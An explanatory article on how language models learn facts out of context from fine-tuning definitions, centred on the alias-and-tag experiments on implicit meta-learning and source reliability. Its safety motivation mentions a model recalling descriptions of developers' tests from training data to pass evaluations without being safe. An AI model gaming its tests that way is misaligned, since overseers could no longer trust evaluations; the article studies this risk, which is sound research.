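# How language models learn facts from definitions in their fine-tuning data

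## What it means to learn a fact out of context

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. A developer first trains it on an enormous collection of documents, which is called pretraining. Anyone with access to the model can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of documents, and this can teach it new facts. Suppose the fine-tuning documents include the line "xyz refers to Cleopatra", and someone later asks the model what xyz did, without mentioning Cleopatra. If the model answers that xyz was a queen, it has done out-of-context reasoning, which means it has used information from training that is absent from the prompt to reach a conclusion without writing out reasoning steps. In-context learning, which is more familiar, uses information in the prompt.

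Much of the interest in this ability comes from AI safety. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Taken out of context* that the papers and code in a model's training data include descriptions of the tests that developers run on models. A model that could recall such a description during a test and act on it might pass without being safe. Whether that is a realistic worry depends on how much a model can do with a fact it has only seen stated.

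### How separate documents meet in the weights

Training breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a document the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) so that the token which really came next becomes more probable. Written out, the quantity that training reduces is

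L = −Σ log p(token *t* | the tokens before *t* in the same document).

The network processes each document separately. While it processes "xyz refers to Cleopatra", it has no access to an encyclopedia article about Cleopatra that it processed at some other time. Only the changes that each document made to the weights remain, so a model that combines the two documents to answer a question must do it through the weights. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) rely on the same logic in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* when they test a model on invented facts. The prompt contains only the question, so any effect of the training must come from the weights.

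Experimenters have to keep a definition and the questions about it in separate context windows. Training software often packs several short documents into one window to save computing time, which could put a definition directly above a question about it. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) avoided this in the alias experiments of *Meta- (Out-of-Context) Learning in Neural Networks*, where random strings stand for famous people, by padding each document to a fixed length instead of packing.

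### Three ways to answer "What did xyz do?"

Berglund and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can arrive at the same output, and their comparison also applies to aliases. For example, three models could all reply "queen", each arriving at it in a different way.

Suppose three language models are asked the same question about xyz, a name that stands for Cleopatra. The first never saw xyz in training, but its prompt begins with the sentence "xyz refers to Cleopatra", so it can use the definition given there. This is in-context learning. The second was fine-tuned on documents that included the question and its answer, so it can reproduce the answer from memory without associating xyz with Cleopatra. The third saw the definition during fine-tuning but no questions about xyz. Only the third is reasoning out of context, because it must connect xyz to Cleopatra, and Cleopatra to what it learned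 about her in pretraining, before it produces the first word of its answer.

The routes produce identical outputs, so the evidence for which one a model used lies in what the experimenter kept out of the prompt and the training data. Keeping clues out is difficult because other training questions about the same alias can reveal whom it refers to. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that a training question giving abc's date of birth as 20 July 356 BC is almost as informative as a definition of abc as Alexander the Great, so they replaced exact dates with decades and centuries. A cleaner test uses a definition-only alias, which has a definition in the training data but no questions about it.

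The ban on written reasoning steps serves a similar purpose. If a model first wrote "xyz is Cleopatra", the missing fact would be in its context, and the model could then read it from there. Berglund and colleagues also give a practical reason, which is that people can monitor the steps a model writes down.

### Internalising a statement, and testing for it

A model can repeat a sentence without treating it as true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues use the word "internalize" for treating a sentence as true. Their example is the false sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". Suppose a model has trained on that sentence and a user in London asks how to get to the tower. If the model has internalized the sentence, it sends the user to Rome, but if it has only memorized it, it may still recommend the train to Paris. They acknowledge that they never define the term formally, so in practice it means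 whatever a given test measures, and it comes in degrees.

The tests form a rough ladder.

| Test | Statement in training | What the tester asks | Passing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the statement | "[tag] xyz Cleopatra" | "[tag] xyz …" | Cleopatra |
| Answering a rephrased question | "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C" | "What happens to Zorvathine below −10 °C?" | It melts |
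| Naming the entity | "[tag] xyz Cleopatra" | "What is the name of xyz?" | Cleopatra |
| Answering about attributes | "[tag] xyz Cleopatra" | "What did xyz do?" | Queen |
| Acting on the fact | "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" | How to reach the tower from London | Travel to Rome |

The tag is a random string that opens a definition in place of a word such as "define". Answering a naming question requires only the link between alias and person, while answering an attribute question also requires a fact about that person from pretraining. Attribute questions therefore tend to be harder, but a model trained on attribute questions about other aliases may answer new ones more accurately than a naming question in a format absent from its training data.

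A model can recite a fact without being able to use it, as O'Neill and colleagues show with Zorvathine, an invented metal that melts below −10 °C. They ask, for instance, whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Lenient grading accepts an answer that only repeats the fact about melting, while strict grading requires the conclusion that the vessel would melt. When they trained models on one statement repeated in two formats, lenient scores exceeded strict ones by 26 to 28 percentage points. Training on 24 varied examples of the same fact, including worked consequences, reduced the gap to 3 or 4 points. An earlier paper, *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?* (Onoe, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), similarly found that models fine-tuned on descriptions of new entities could reproduce the exact facts but did substantially worse at drawing inferences from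 them.

So the bare definition is a hard case, and perhaps an unnatural one. In *FictionalQA* (2025), a set of experiments with invented events, training on terse structured lists of facts improved question answering less than training on more diverse documents did. A model can also retain a trace of a fact when it fails every question about it, so wrong answers are weak evidence that training left nothing behind. O'Neill and colleagues wrote twenty facts into a model one after another and found 54 cases in which it then failed every question about an earlier fact. In those cases, the statement of the fact kept a median of 69% of its original gain in log-probability.

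### Exact match and the cost of guessing

Most of the alias results are exact-match scores, the share of questions for which the model's answer equals one of the accepted answers. Exact match is easy to compute and rules out lenient grading, but it counts a correct answer as wrong if the wording is unexpected.

A model can also get an exact-match score above zero without knowing anything about the aliases. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ask about six attributes of each person: gender, date of birth, date of death, region, occupation and nationality. Their main dataset contains 2,000 men and 2,000 women, so a model that always answers "male" gets half the gender questions right. Gender makes up a sixth of the questions, so this alone gives a score of 1/6 × 1/2, or about 8%. Guessing also gets some occupation questions right, because the answers come from a limited set of categories and some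 are more common than others. An exact-match score of, say, 20% therefore means little until we subtract the same model's score on aliases that never appeared in its training.

Models also score above zero on other datasets without having learned the facts, though these scores are usually lower. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026), six base models scored between 3.8% and 6.0% on questions about facts they had not yet trained on, and the larger models did no better than the small ones. Under lenient grading, O'Neill and colleagues found that their original model scored 4% without access to the fact and 91% with the fact in its prompt, so even a model that had transferred the fact perfectly into its weights would probably score below 100%.

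### Where the term comes from

The phrase "out of context" began as a play on "in-context". The workshop paper *Out-of-Context Meta-Learning in Large Language Models* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger, 2023) described models that came to absorb some kinds of statement more readily than others, a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn. A longer version from the same year used "out-of-context learning" for the simpler effect, in which a definition in one document changes the answers to questions in another. The researchers later replaced both names with "implicit meta-learning", to emphasise the change in how the model learns.

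By then Berglund and colleagues had borrowed the term "out-of-context", with credit, and applied it to reasoning. They described out-of-context reasoning as the ability to recall facts from training and use them at test time, even though the prompt is not directly related to those facts. Their more careful definition involves a prompt *x* and a training document *d* whose connection only a sophisticated reader would notice. A model reasons out of context if *d* influences its output on *x*. They admit that they have no rigorous account of "sophisticated", and that nearly everything a language model does draws to some degree on information outside the prompt. The definition therefore describes one end of a scale rather than a separate kind of process.

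Owain Evans, a co-author of that paper, has since used a looser definition. In a December 2023 talk, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, he described conclusions with a logical or linguistic form that a model reaches without chain-of-thought, the written steps a model may produce before its answer. The primer by Evans (2026), *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, covers any conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when the reasoning is not in the context window. His example is asking a model who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately answers "Camilo José Cela" has presumably combined two facts from pretraining, her birth in 1989 and that year's prize, without writing either down. The primer also counts mental arithmetic, where the prompt contains every number but the working isn't written out.

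Evans notes that other definitions exist, and the narrower one is still used. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) follows Berglund and colleagues in explaining the term as recalling specific facts from training that are not in context. The narrow sense is the useful one for experiments that plant a statement and then look for its effects, since the arithmetic case involves no planted statement.

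### Stated facts and unstated patterns

Both senses also cover a different ability, which is inferring a fact that no training document states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between known cities and places with labels such as "City 50337", which stood for Paris. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so a near neighbour could not reveal the answer. Each unknown place had about 5,000 examples. When asked which city a label stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when it was instead given up to 200 of the documents in its prompt and not allowed to use chain-of-thought.

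The definition "xyz refers to Cleopatra" states the whole link in one line, which a person searching the training data could find and delete. The distance data has no such line stating that City 50337 is Paris. Learning from stated facts is the simpler problem because the model does not have to infer the fact, but it is still uncertain how much use the model can make of it.

### Two meanings of "without question-answer training"

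Models in this research are often described as answering questions about a fact "without question-answer training". The phrase can mean that fine-tuning included no questions about the particular alias being tested, or that it included no questions at all. In the main experiment of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, the model saw no questions about the definition-only aliases but trained on thousands of questions about other aliases, so only the first meaning applies. In a side experiment, the same researchers trained a model on definitions alone, with "is" and "is not" in place of random tags. The "is" statements had the stronger effect on naming questions, but not on attribute questions.

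Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, measured how much practice with varied phrasings can matter. They trained two copies of a small model, Pythia-410M, on a set of capitals. One copy saw these only as plain statements ("The capital of X is Y"), while the other saw them in five forms, including a question and a short dialogue. Both copies then learned a separate set of 1,000 invented capitals from plain statements alone. Afterward, both completed "The capital of X is" correctly more than 99% of the time. But when the prompt was a list item, "- Capital of X:", which neither copy had seen in fine-tuning, the statement-only copy scored 0.0% and the other scored 97.7%.

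With four times as much training on the new capitals, the score stayed at 0.0%. Earlier practice with *wrong* capitals raised the score on the list form to 63.9%, so the practice must have taught mostly something other than geography. Five-form practice helped less with the wording "X's capital is", where it raised the score only from 3.9% to 16.5%. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger model with different pretraining, already scored 60.3% on the list form without the extra practice. Pretraining data contains many questions and answers, so even a model whose fine-tuning data contained none has already been trained on them.

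## The alias experiment

Pretrained models have already practised answering questions, so a high score alone is weak evidence of how much a model learned from a definition. Comparing definitions that differ in only one respect is more informative. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did this in their 2023 alias experiment. They first fine-tuned a model on questions and definitions, using one tag at the start of definitions that fit the questions and another at the start of those that did not. They then fine-tuned it on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases more accurately when their definitions began with the tag that had marked the fitting definitions in the first stage.

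The revised version, *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024), appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference. A July 2024 post by Krasheninnikov with the same title compares the tags to websites. Suppose a model's training data includes a Wikipedia page stating that "bgn" means Charles Darwin, and a post on 4chan, an anonymous message board, stating that "qwe" means Marie Curie. A person would probably trust the Wikipedia page more. The experiment tests whether ordinary training can give a language model a similar bias.

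### The people and the questions

The people in the experiment come from the Cross-Verified Database, which has basic data on 2.23 million notable people from 3500 BC to 2018. The researchers removed everyone whose name contained a non-alphanumeric character, then kept the 2,000 men and 2,000 women with the most Wikipedia readers. Fame matters because the definition gives only a name, so the model must already know about the person.

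Six templates produce the questions.

| Attribute | Question | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | What was the gender of xyz? | male |
| Date of birth | When was xyz born? | 19 century |
| Date of death | When did xyz die? | 1910s |
| Region | In which region did xyz live? | Europe |
| Occupation | What did xyz do? | actor |
| Nationality | What was the nationality of xyz? | France |

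By design, none of the six question templates reveals anything about the person. If one did, as in "When did nml announce iPhone 4s?", a model could give the date without knowing that nml stands for Steve Jobs, and the definition of nml would not help it.

The researchers made the dates less precise so that the answers wouldn't identify a person. They replaced years before 1900 with centuries and years from 1900 to 1999 with decades, and left later years unchanged. One answer can still reveal something about another, since a person born in the 18th century must have died in the 18th or 19th. The researchers were unsure whether they needed to make the dates less precise.

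### Aliases, tags and groups

Each person's alias is a random string of five characters that replaces the name in every question about that person. (The examples use three-letter aliases for readability.) A definition consists of a tag, the alias and a name, in that order, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the tag. The effect mostly disappears when the name comes before the alias.

The tags are random six-character strings. The researchers avoided the word "define" because the model might have relied on what it had learned about definitions in pretraining. A random string had no meaning in pretraining, so the model must have learned what the tag indicates during fine-tuning. The experiment also worked without the bare three-part format, using definitions in which the tag preceded a full sentence, such as "According to many texts, xyz refers to Cleopatra."

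A definition is consistent if it names the person whom the questions about its alias describe, and inconsistent if it names somebody else. In the first stage, only consistent definitions begin with the reliable tag, and only inconsistent ones begin with the unreliable tag. The researchers randomly divided the 4,000 people into eight groups.

| Group | Stage | People | Definition in training | Questions in training | Held-out attribute questions per person |
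|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable tag with questions | First | 1,000 | Consistent | 5 per person | 1 |
| Unreliable tag with questions | First | 1,000 | Inconsistent | 5 per person | 1 |
| Questions only | First | 400 | None | 5 per person | 1 |
| Real names | First | 400 | None | 5 per person, with the name left in | 1 |
| Reliable tag, definition only | Second | 320 | Names the right person | None | 6 |
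| Unreliable tag, definition only | Second | 320 | Names the right person | None | 6 |
| New tag, definition only | Second | 320 | Names the right person | None | 6 |
| Never seen | Neither | 240 | None | None | 6 |

The definitions in the definition-only group with the unreliable tag are just as correct as those with the reliable tag. If a definition links qwe to Marie Curie, the test counts an answer as right when it is true of Curie. Nothing in the second stage contradicts these definitions. The only sign that they might be untrustworthy is the tag, which appeared at the start of inconsistent definitions in the first stage.

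The 2024 version added the group with the new tag as a further comparison. In the 2023 preprint, the two definition-only groups and the group the model never saw each contained 400 people.

### The training runs

The main experiments use Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion weights, pretrained on a public text collection, the Pile. Each definition and each question-answer pair is a separate document, padded to 64 tokens.

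Training runs for 20 epochs (complete passes through the data) in the first stage and 10 in the second. An optimisation method called Adafactor updates the weights after every 256 documents, and the other settings are the defaults of the HuggingFace Transformers software library.

The second stage is surprisingly short. The first-stage data contains 2,000 definitions and 14,000 questions, so 20 epochs amount to 1,250 updates to the weights. The second-stage data contains only 960 definitions, so 10 epochs take about 40 updates. The definition-only groups all start this stage with the same weights, so the differences between them at the end must have arisen during those 40 updates.

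The researchers repeated the procedure 20 times with different random seeds. Each seed produced new aliases and tags and a new division of people into groups. This guards against accidents such as a tag that resembles a meaningful word, or a group with unusually many well-known actors. One run takes about six hours on a single A100 GPU, so all 20 would take about 120 hours.

### Following the aliases from training to test

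The researchers illustrate each stage with an alias of each kind. In the first stage, the training data contains the reliable tag followed by "xyz Cleopatra". It also contains questions and answers saying that xyz was born in the 1st century BC and lived in Egypt, both of which are true of Cleopatra. If the question about xyz's occupation is held out from training, the model can still answer it correctly by connecting xyz to Cleopatra and Cleopatra to "queen".

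The unreliable tag precedes the definition "abc Socrates". But in the questions and answers, abc lived in the United Kingdom, died in the 19th century and was a king. These answers all describe one real person in the dataset, who is not Socrates. A model that treated the definition as true would predict the answers worse than a model that ignored it.

The second stage introduces two aliases the model has never seen. The reliable tag precedes "bgn Darwin" and the unreliable tag precedes "qwe Curie". Before this stage, the model answers "king" when asked what bgn or qwe did, a sensible guess because the data contains a lot of royalty. Afterward, it answers "scientist" for bgn but still "king" for qwe.

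This picture is idealised. The experiment measured a difference in accuracy between groups of several hundred aliases, which does not show that the model treats every definition with one tag as true and ignores every definition with the other.

### First-stage results

On held-out attribute questions, the model scored higher for aliases with consistent definitions than for aliases that had questions but no definition. Aliases with inconsistent definitions scored slightly lower than those with no definition. The researchers describe the differences as small but significant and plot the scores over training, with 95% confidence intervals across the 20 runs.

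Consistent definitions help because connecting xyz to Cleopatra lowers the training loss. Once the model makes this connection, it can predict all five training answers about xyz from what it has already learned about her. The same connection then helps it answer the sixth question.

The harm from inconsistent definitions is harder to explain. Treating "abc Socrates" as true makes the training answers about abc harder to predict, yet the model still absorbed some of it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that usefulness for predicting other documents cannot be the only reason a model internalises a definition. Perhaps learning to reproduce the string "abc Socrates" associates the two names, and the association carries over to questions whether or not it is useful there. The measured harm probably also understates how much the model absorbed, since a wrong definition can still lead to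 some correct answers. With equal numbers of men and women in the data, a definition that names a random person has about an even chance of getting the gender right.

The model scored only slightly higher on people whose real names stayed in the questions than on aliases with questions only, so hiding the name reduced accuracy less than one might expect. On people it had never seen in fine-tuning, the model still scored well above zero by guessing, but lower than on aliases with questions only. Five answers about an alias therefore help the model with a sixth, even without a definition linking the alias to a person.

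This last finding limits what the first stage can show. The model can learn about a first-stage alias from its definition and from its five training answers, and the tag always indicates whether the two agree. A reliable definition might have more influence only because the answers support it, so the model could produce these results without having learned anything about the tags.

### Second-stage results

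The second stage includes no questions, which rules out this alternative explanation. After fine-tuning on definitions alone, the model answered attribute questions more accurately for aliases with the reliable tag than for aliases with the unreliable one. The researchers call this the most interesting result of their paper, and they later named the effect implicit meta-learning. It also appeared in other models and on a second dataset, with some exceptions.

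The comparison is fair because the two groups differ so little. People are assigned to the groups at random, all the definitions name the right person, and both tags appeared equally often in the first stage. The timing is also the same, which matters because a model's activations can show when it learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, reused the alias design with 16,000 people and fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, on six sets of questions one after another. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that test whether information can be read from a model's internal activations. The probes could tell aliases in the earliest set from those in the latest with over 90% accuracy, including aliases the probes had not been trained on.

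A fine-tuned model therefore retains information about when it learned about an alias. Any difference between first-stage and second-stage aliases could come from this timing as well as from what the model read. Comparing the two tags within the second stage avoids the problem.

### Why the training loss does not reward the difference

In the first stage, internalising a reliable definition lowers the loss on the questions that go with it. In the second stage there are no such questions. For a definition made up of a tag *g*, an alias *a* and a name *n*, the loss is

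L = −log p(*g*) − log p(*a* | *g*) − log p(*n* | *g*, *a*).

Each term in the loss concerns only the text of the definition, so the probability of answering "scientist" to "What did bgn do?" does not appear in it. Two sets of weights might both reproduce "bgn Darwin" perfectly after the tag, yet one could answer "king" and the other "scientist". Their losses on the definition would be identical, so training on it does not directly favor either one. *Implicit capabilities of language models* (2025), a Cambridge doctoral thesis that revisits the experiment, notes that the loss treats all the statements identically.

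Within each stage, the training losses on reliable and unreliable definitions were essentially the same, which suggests that the model learned the text of both about equally well. Neither kind should be easier to memorise, because both have the same length and format, both pair a random string with a famous name, and both tags are equally common.

The losses on the first-stage training questions were indistinguishable too, even though the held-out questions showed a gap. Twenty epochs are probably enough for the model to memorise the five answers about an alias with or without help from a definition.

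The equal losses are good but not conclusive evidence. If the reported loss averages over every token of a definition, it includes the tokens of the random alias as well as those of the name. That average could hide a small difference in how well the model learned the names.

If the loss does not favour the reliable tag in the second stage, the difference must come from the model's weights at the start of that stage. After the first stage, an update on a definition with the reliable tag changes the model's later answers more than an update on one with the unreliable tag. The researchers do not claim to have a conclusive explanation for why the first stage has this effect.

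### Asking for the name

Attribute questions test the link between alias and person only indirectly. The researchers therefore also asked naming questions in four versions: what the name of xyz is, what xyz means, what it stands for and who xyz is. None of these appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the model must use the definition in a new format to answer correctly.

The model again did better with the reliable tag, in both stages and on all four versions. The gap between the tags was substantially larger than on attribute questions. Guessing may account for part of the difference. Lucky guesses raise the attribute scores for both tags, which narrows the gap, but a model has almost no chance of guessing one name out of thousands.

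For inconsistent definitions, the correct answer depends on the kind of question. For example, abc is defined as Socrates, but its questions describe a British king. A model that internalised this definition would score lower on attribute questions, where the correct answer fits the king, but higher on the main naming test, where the correct answer is Socrates. Both results indicate that the model internalised the inconsistent definitions less than the consistent ones, but did not ignore them.

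The researchers also checked whether the model would name the person the questions described. It never did in any of the tests. The models of Treutlein, Choi and colleagues often named an unstated city, but they had thousands of examples for each one. The model here had only five answers with blurred dates, which may fit several people. Still, the result suggests that when the model names the right person, it has learned the name from the definition instead of working it out from the answers.

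### Putting the definitions in the prompt

The researchers also ran a version of the experiment in which the model had the definitions in its context when answering. For all groups that had definitions, they placed each alias's definition directly before every question about it, both in training and at test time. The model trained only on the first-stage groups, so the second-stage aliases and their definitions first appeared in the test.

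In this version, the model learned to use definitions with the reliable tag and ignore those with the unreliable tag, and it did the same for the new aliases. This is in-context learning, which directly lowers the training loss. The model can use "xyz Cleopatra" after the reliable tag to predict the answer that follows, whereas using "abc Socrates" after the unreliable tag would mislead it. Once the model has learned to treat the tags differently, it can do so for any alias.

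In the main experiment, when someone asks the fine-tuned model what bgn did, the prompt contains neither the definition nor the tag, so the model cannot use the tag to judge how far to rely on the definition. The tag's influence must already be in the weights, either because the update stored the definition differently or because something stored along with the definition affects how the model uses it later. Saying that the model "learned what the tags mean" therefore explains the version with definitions in the prompt much better than it explains the main result.

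### One stage or two

The effect does not require two stages of training. The researchers mixed all the training data and fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on it for 20 epochs, with 10 seeds. The reliable tag again had the advantage on attribute questions and on all four kinds of naming question, and the 2023 preprint describes the effect as about as significant as before.

They nevertheless consider the mixed version less clean, because the model learns about the tags and the definition-only aliases at the same time, and the two processes might affect each other in ways that are hard to trace. With two stages, the model finishes learning about the tags before it sees the first definition-only alias. The researchers can test it immediately before the second stage and after every epoch, so they know that training on the new definitions caused the difference between the tags.

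The mixed version has its own advantage, however, because the model sees questions throughout training. The effect still appears, so it seems unlikely to depend on the absence of questions in the second stage of the two-stage design.

### How this differs from designed meta-learning

Researchers had previously built algorithms to make a model learn better from later data. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017) introduced a well-known one, MAML, which chooses starting weights from which a small amount of further training produces a large improvement on a new task.

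Suppose someone applied MAML to the aliases. The algorithm would first take a trial step on a definition, changing the weights θ to

θ′ = θ − α ∇L_def(θ),

where ∇L_def(θ) is the gradient of the loss on the definition (the direction in which that loss rises fastest) and α is the size of the step. It would then measure the loss on the questions with the *changed* weights, L_questions(θ′), and adjust the original weights θ to reduce it. Because θ′ already contains a gradient, this adjustment requires the gradient of a gradient. MAML would thus train the model directly for the ability to answer questions after learning a definition.

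Ordinary fine-tuning in the first stage does something simpler. It reduces

L_def(θ) + L_questions(θ),

where both losses depend on the same current weights. No step of the procedure calculates how an update on a definition would affect the answers to questions. Yet after the first stage, updates on one kind of definition affect those answers more than updates on the other kind. That is why the researchers call the meta-learning implicit.

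They also distinguish their use of "implicit meta-learning" from work that applies the phrase to models that adapt from one step to the next while processing a single sequence. In the alias experiment, the model adapts across successive updates to its weights, as in MAML.

MAML aims for rapid progress on any new task of a given type. The evidence here shows only that the model learned more from definitions with one tag than from definitions with another, not that it became a better learner in general. Krasheninnikov lists how to separate implicit meta-learning from more ordinary kinds of generalisation as an open question. The answer wouldn't change the results, but it affects how surprising they are. A model that had merely extended a habit from old aliases to new ones would also answer better about bgn than about qwe, so we can't distinguish the two explanations from the accuracy scores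 alone.

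## Where the alias result weakens or fails

### A tag with no record

The gap between the two tags could arise because the model learned to take more from definitions with the reliable tag, or because it learned to take less from definitions with the unreliable one. The 2023 data had no other tags, so the results fitted both explanations. In 2024, Krasheninnikov and colleagues added a new tag, which can help to distinguish the two explanations because the model has had no chance to learn whether definitions with this tag fit the questions.

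After the second stage, the model answered "What is the name of xyz?" correctly more often for aliases with the new tag than for those with the reliable tag, even though the new tag had not been used before and the reliable tag had opened 1,000 consistent definitions. Aliases with the unreliable tag scored lowest. If the model had learned to give more weight to definitions with the reliable tag, aliases with that tag should have scored highest, with the new tag second. The researchers write that they are unsure how to explain this result.

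These scores make more sense if the model mainly learned to discount the unreliable tag. A pretrained model might absorb a definition equally well whatever string precedes it, and the first stage might then have taught it to absorb less after the unreliable tag. The training data would favor this change because a model that treats "abc Socrates" as true predicts the five answers about abc worse.

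But discounting alone would give the new tag and the reliable tag equal results, so something else must have lowered the reliable tag's result. Perhaps the model had completed the reliable tag with the same 1,000 alias-name pairs for so long that it adjusted less easily to new ones. Or perhaps it learned to use reliable definitions specifically for the six attributes, which would not help with names, but both explanations are guesses.

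The order reversed when the researchers mixed all the data and trained the model in a single stage. The model then internalised definitions with the reliable tag more than those with the new tag, as we would expect if it had learned to rely on the reliable tag. In this version it trained on the new-tag definitions for all 20 epochs, alongside questions about other aliases, whereas in the two-stage version it got about 40 updates on definitions alone. Either difference might contribute to the reversal. Developers generally mix their sources during pretraining, so the single-stage result may be the better guide to it.

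The distinction matters for steering a model by marking its training documents. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that teaching models which sources are reliable could help against misinformation. A developer could mark good documents and expect the model to absorb them more than the rest, but only if it learns to trust the mark. If it learns only to discount unreliable sources, marking good documents has no advantage over leaving them unmarked, and a false document from an unfamiliar source would have its full effect. The 2024 paper's title refers to trusting more reliable sources. The gap between the two original tags supports that as a comparison, but on naming questions after two-stage training, the model did not favour the reliable tag over an unknown one.

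### When the tag is sometimes wrong

In the main experiment, the tags predict perfectly whether a definition fits the questions. Real sources have mixed records, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how well the tags predict consistency. They added two groups to the first stage, one with inconsistent definitions that open with the reliable tag and one with consistent definitions that open with the unreliable tag. The sizes of the groups depend on a fraction

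α = (aliases with the reliable tag and a consistent definition) / (all first-stage aliases with the reliable tag).

A fraction α of the definitions with the reliable tag are consistent, and the same fraction of those with the unreliable tag are inconsistent. The main experiment uses α = 1. At α = 0.5, each tag is right half the time, so the tags don't predict whether a definition is consistent.

At α = 0.5, the model still internalised consistent definitions more than inconsistent ones in the first stage, but it treated new definitions alike whichever tag they had. The data still had two random strings in front of definitions and lacked only their relation to the questions, so that relation must produce the tags' effect. The gap between the tags widened as α rose.

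The result at α = 0.95 is stranger, because the model internalised wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct definitions with the unreliable tag. If each tag has 1,000 aliases, 50 definitions with the reliable tag are wrong and 50 with the unreliable tag are correct. One of the wrong definitions might link xyz to Cleopatra when all five training answers about xyz describe somebody else. One of the correct definitions might link abc to Socrates, with five answers that fit him. Learning the link for abc would help the model predict its training answers, while learning the link for xyz would hurt. The tag's record across other aliases outweighed this evidence about the alias itself.

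Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that the model's predictions rest more on the definitions than on the training answers. That slightly overstates the result, because the scores come from a naming question. In the main experiment the model never managed to name a person from the training answers alone, so a naming question is poorly suited to comparing their influence with the definition's. An attribute question would be a fairer test, since the model could answer as if xyz were either Cleopatra or the person in the training answers.

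This experiment also cannot show whether the model learns to trust the reliable tag or to discount the unreliable one. Changing α makes the reliable tag less reliable and the unreliable tag less unreliable at the same time, so the gap would shrink in either case. Holding one tag at 50% reliability and varying only the other would distinguish the two explanations.

### Bigger models and harder facts

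The effect grows with model size. Among the Pythia models, it first becomes noticeable at 1 billion weights. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expected this, because a model can detect that "abc Socrates" conflicts with "abc lived in the UK" only if it has learned where Socrates lived. But the trend is hard to interpret, because a larger model can also answer more questions about any person it has correctly identified. The gap between the tags could therefore widen with size even if the tags influenced small and large models equally. The effect also appears in the larger models of GPT-Neo, an earlier open family, and in the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2.

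A second dataset consists of questions about films, books and other creative works. It comes from T-REx, a collection of facts that each link a subject to an object by a relation such as "director" or "genre". The researchers selected about 6,900 works with four questions each. They trained on three of the questions and held out the fourth for first-stage aliases, and held out all four for second-stage aliases. The two dozen question templates cover topics such as the publisher, the language and where a film was shot. Questions about people, such as the screenwriter, ask only for a first name because a full name might reveal which work it is.

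Pythia-2.8B also showed the tag effect on this dataset, on attribute questions and on all the naming questions, across 30 runs. The effect on attribute questions appears smaller than for famous people, which the researchers explain by the difficulty of the questions. A model that correctly links an alias to a film still can't give the first name of the film's editor if it didn't learn that name in pretraining, so the smaller effect is weak evidence that the model formed weaker links. Among the GPT-Neo models, only the largest showed the effect on these questions.

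### The mixed evidence from T5

All the models above are decoder-only transformers, which predict each token of a document from those before it. T5 has a different design, in which one part of the network (the encoder) reads an input and another (the decoder) writes an output. Only the output counts towards the training loss. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore had to decide how to divide a definition, and they made the tag and the alias the input and the name the output. With the tag *g*, alias *a* and name *n*, the loss on a definition becomes

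L = −log p(*n* | *g*, *a*).

T5 never has to learn to predict the random strings, so if the tag effect still appears in T5, it cannot depend on the model learning to write out the tag or the alias.

The main text of the 2024 paper lists T5-3B, with 3 billion weights, among the successful replications and concludes that the effect isn't specific to decoder-only models. The detailed results are more mixed. In the 2023 preprint, Krasheninnikov and colleagues described the tag effect as clearly present in two-stage training on famous people, but on films and books T5 showed neither the first-stage nor the second-stage difference. When they trained T5 on all the data together, something like the effect seemed to appear on both datasets, but accuracy fell during training, and they commented that "it is not clear what is actually going on".

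The T5 experiment is at best a partial replication, because the effect appeared on only one of two datasets, the one about famous people. Even on that dataset, consistent and inconsistent definitions barely differed in the first stage, although the later effect is supposed to come from what the model learns there. T5 also scored close to zero on every naming question. It had been trained to output "Cleopatra" after the tag and "xyz", but it could hardly ever do so when answering a question.

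| Model | Data | Training | Advantage of the reliable tag over the unreliable one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Famous people | Two stages | Noticeable from 1 billion weights, larger in bigger models |
| GPT-Neo | Famous people | Two stages | Present in the larger models |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Famous people | Two stages | Present |
| Pythia-2.8B | Films and books | Two stages | Present, but smaller on attribute questions |
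| GPT-Neo | Films and books | Two stages | Present only in the largest model |
| T5-3B | Famous people | Two stages | Present, with naming scores near zero |
| T5-3B | Films and books | Two stages | Absent |
| T5-3B | Both | Single stage | Unclear |

### Numbers in place of people

Every result so far relies on facts learned in pretraining. Pretraining data also contains many definitions, corrections and denials, from which a model may have learned to give some statements less weight than others. To test whether the effect depends on pretraining, Krasheninnikov and colleagues built a task that a model can learn from scratch.

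Each alias stands for a whole number from 0 to 99. A definition contains a tag, an alias and its number, such as 42. A question gives the alias and a list of eight numbers, and the model must answer "Yes" if the alias's number is in the list and "No" otherwise. The first stage includes 80% of the 8,000 aliases, with 12 questions for each, half of which have the answer "Yes". The other 20% have definitions but no questions, and half of these aliases get each tag. The model has the same design as the smallest Pythia, with 70 million weights, but starts from random weights. It trains for 100 epochs on the first stage and 40 on the second.

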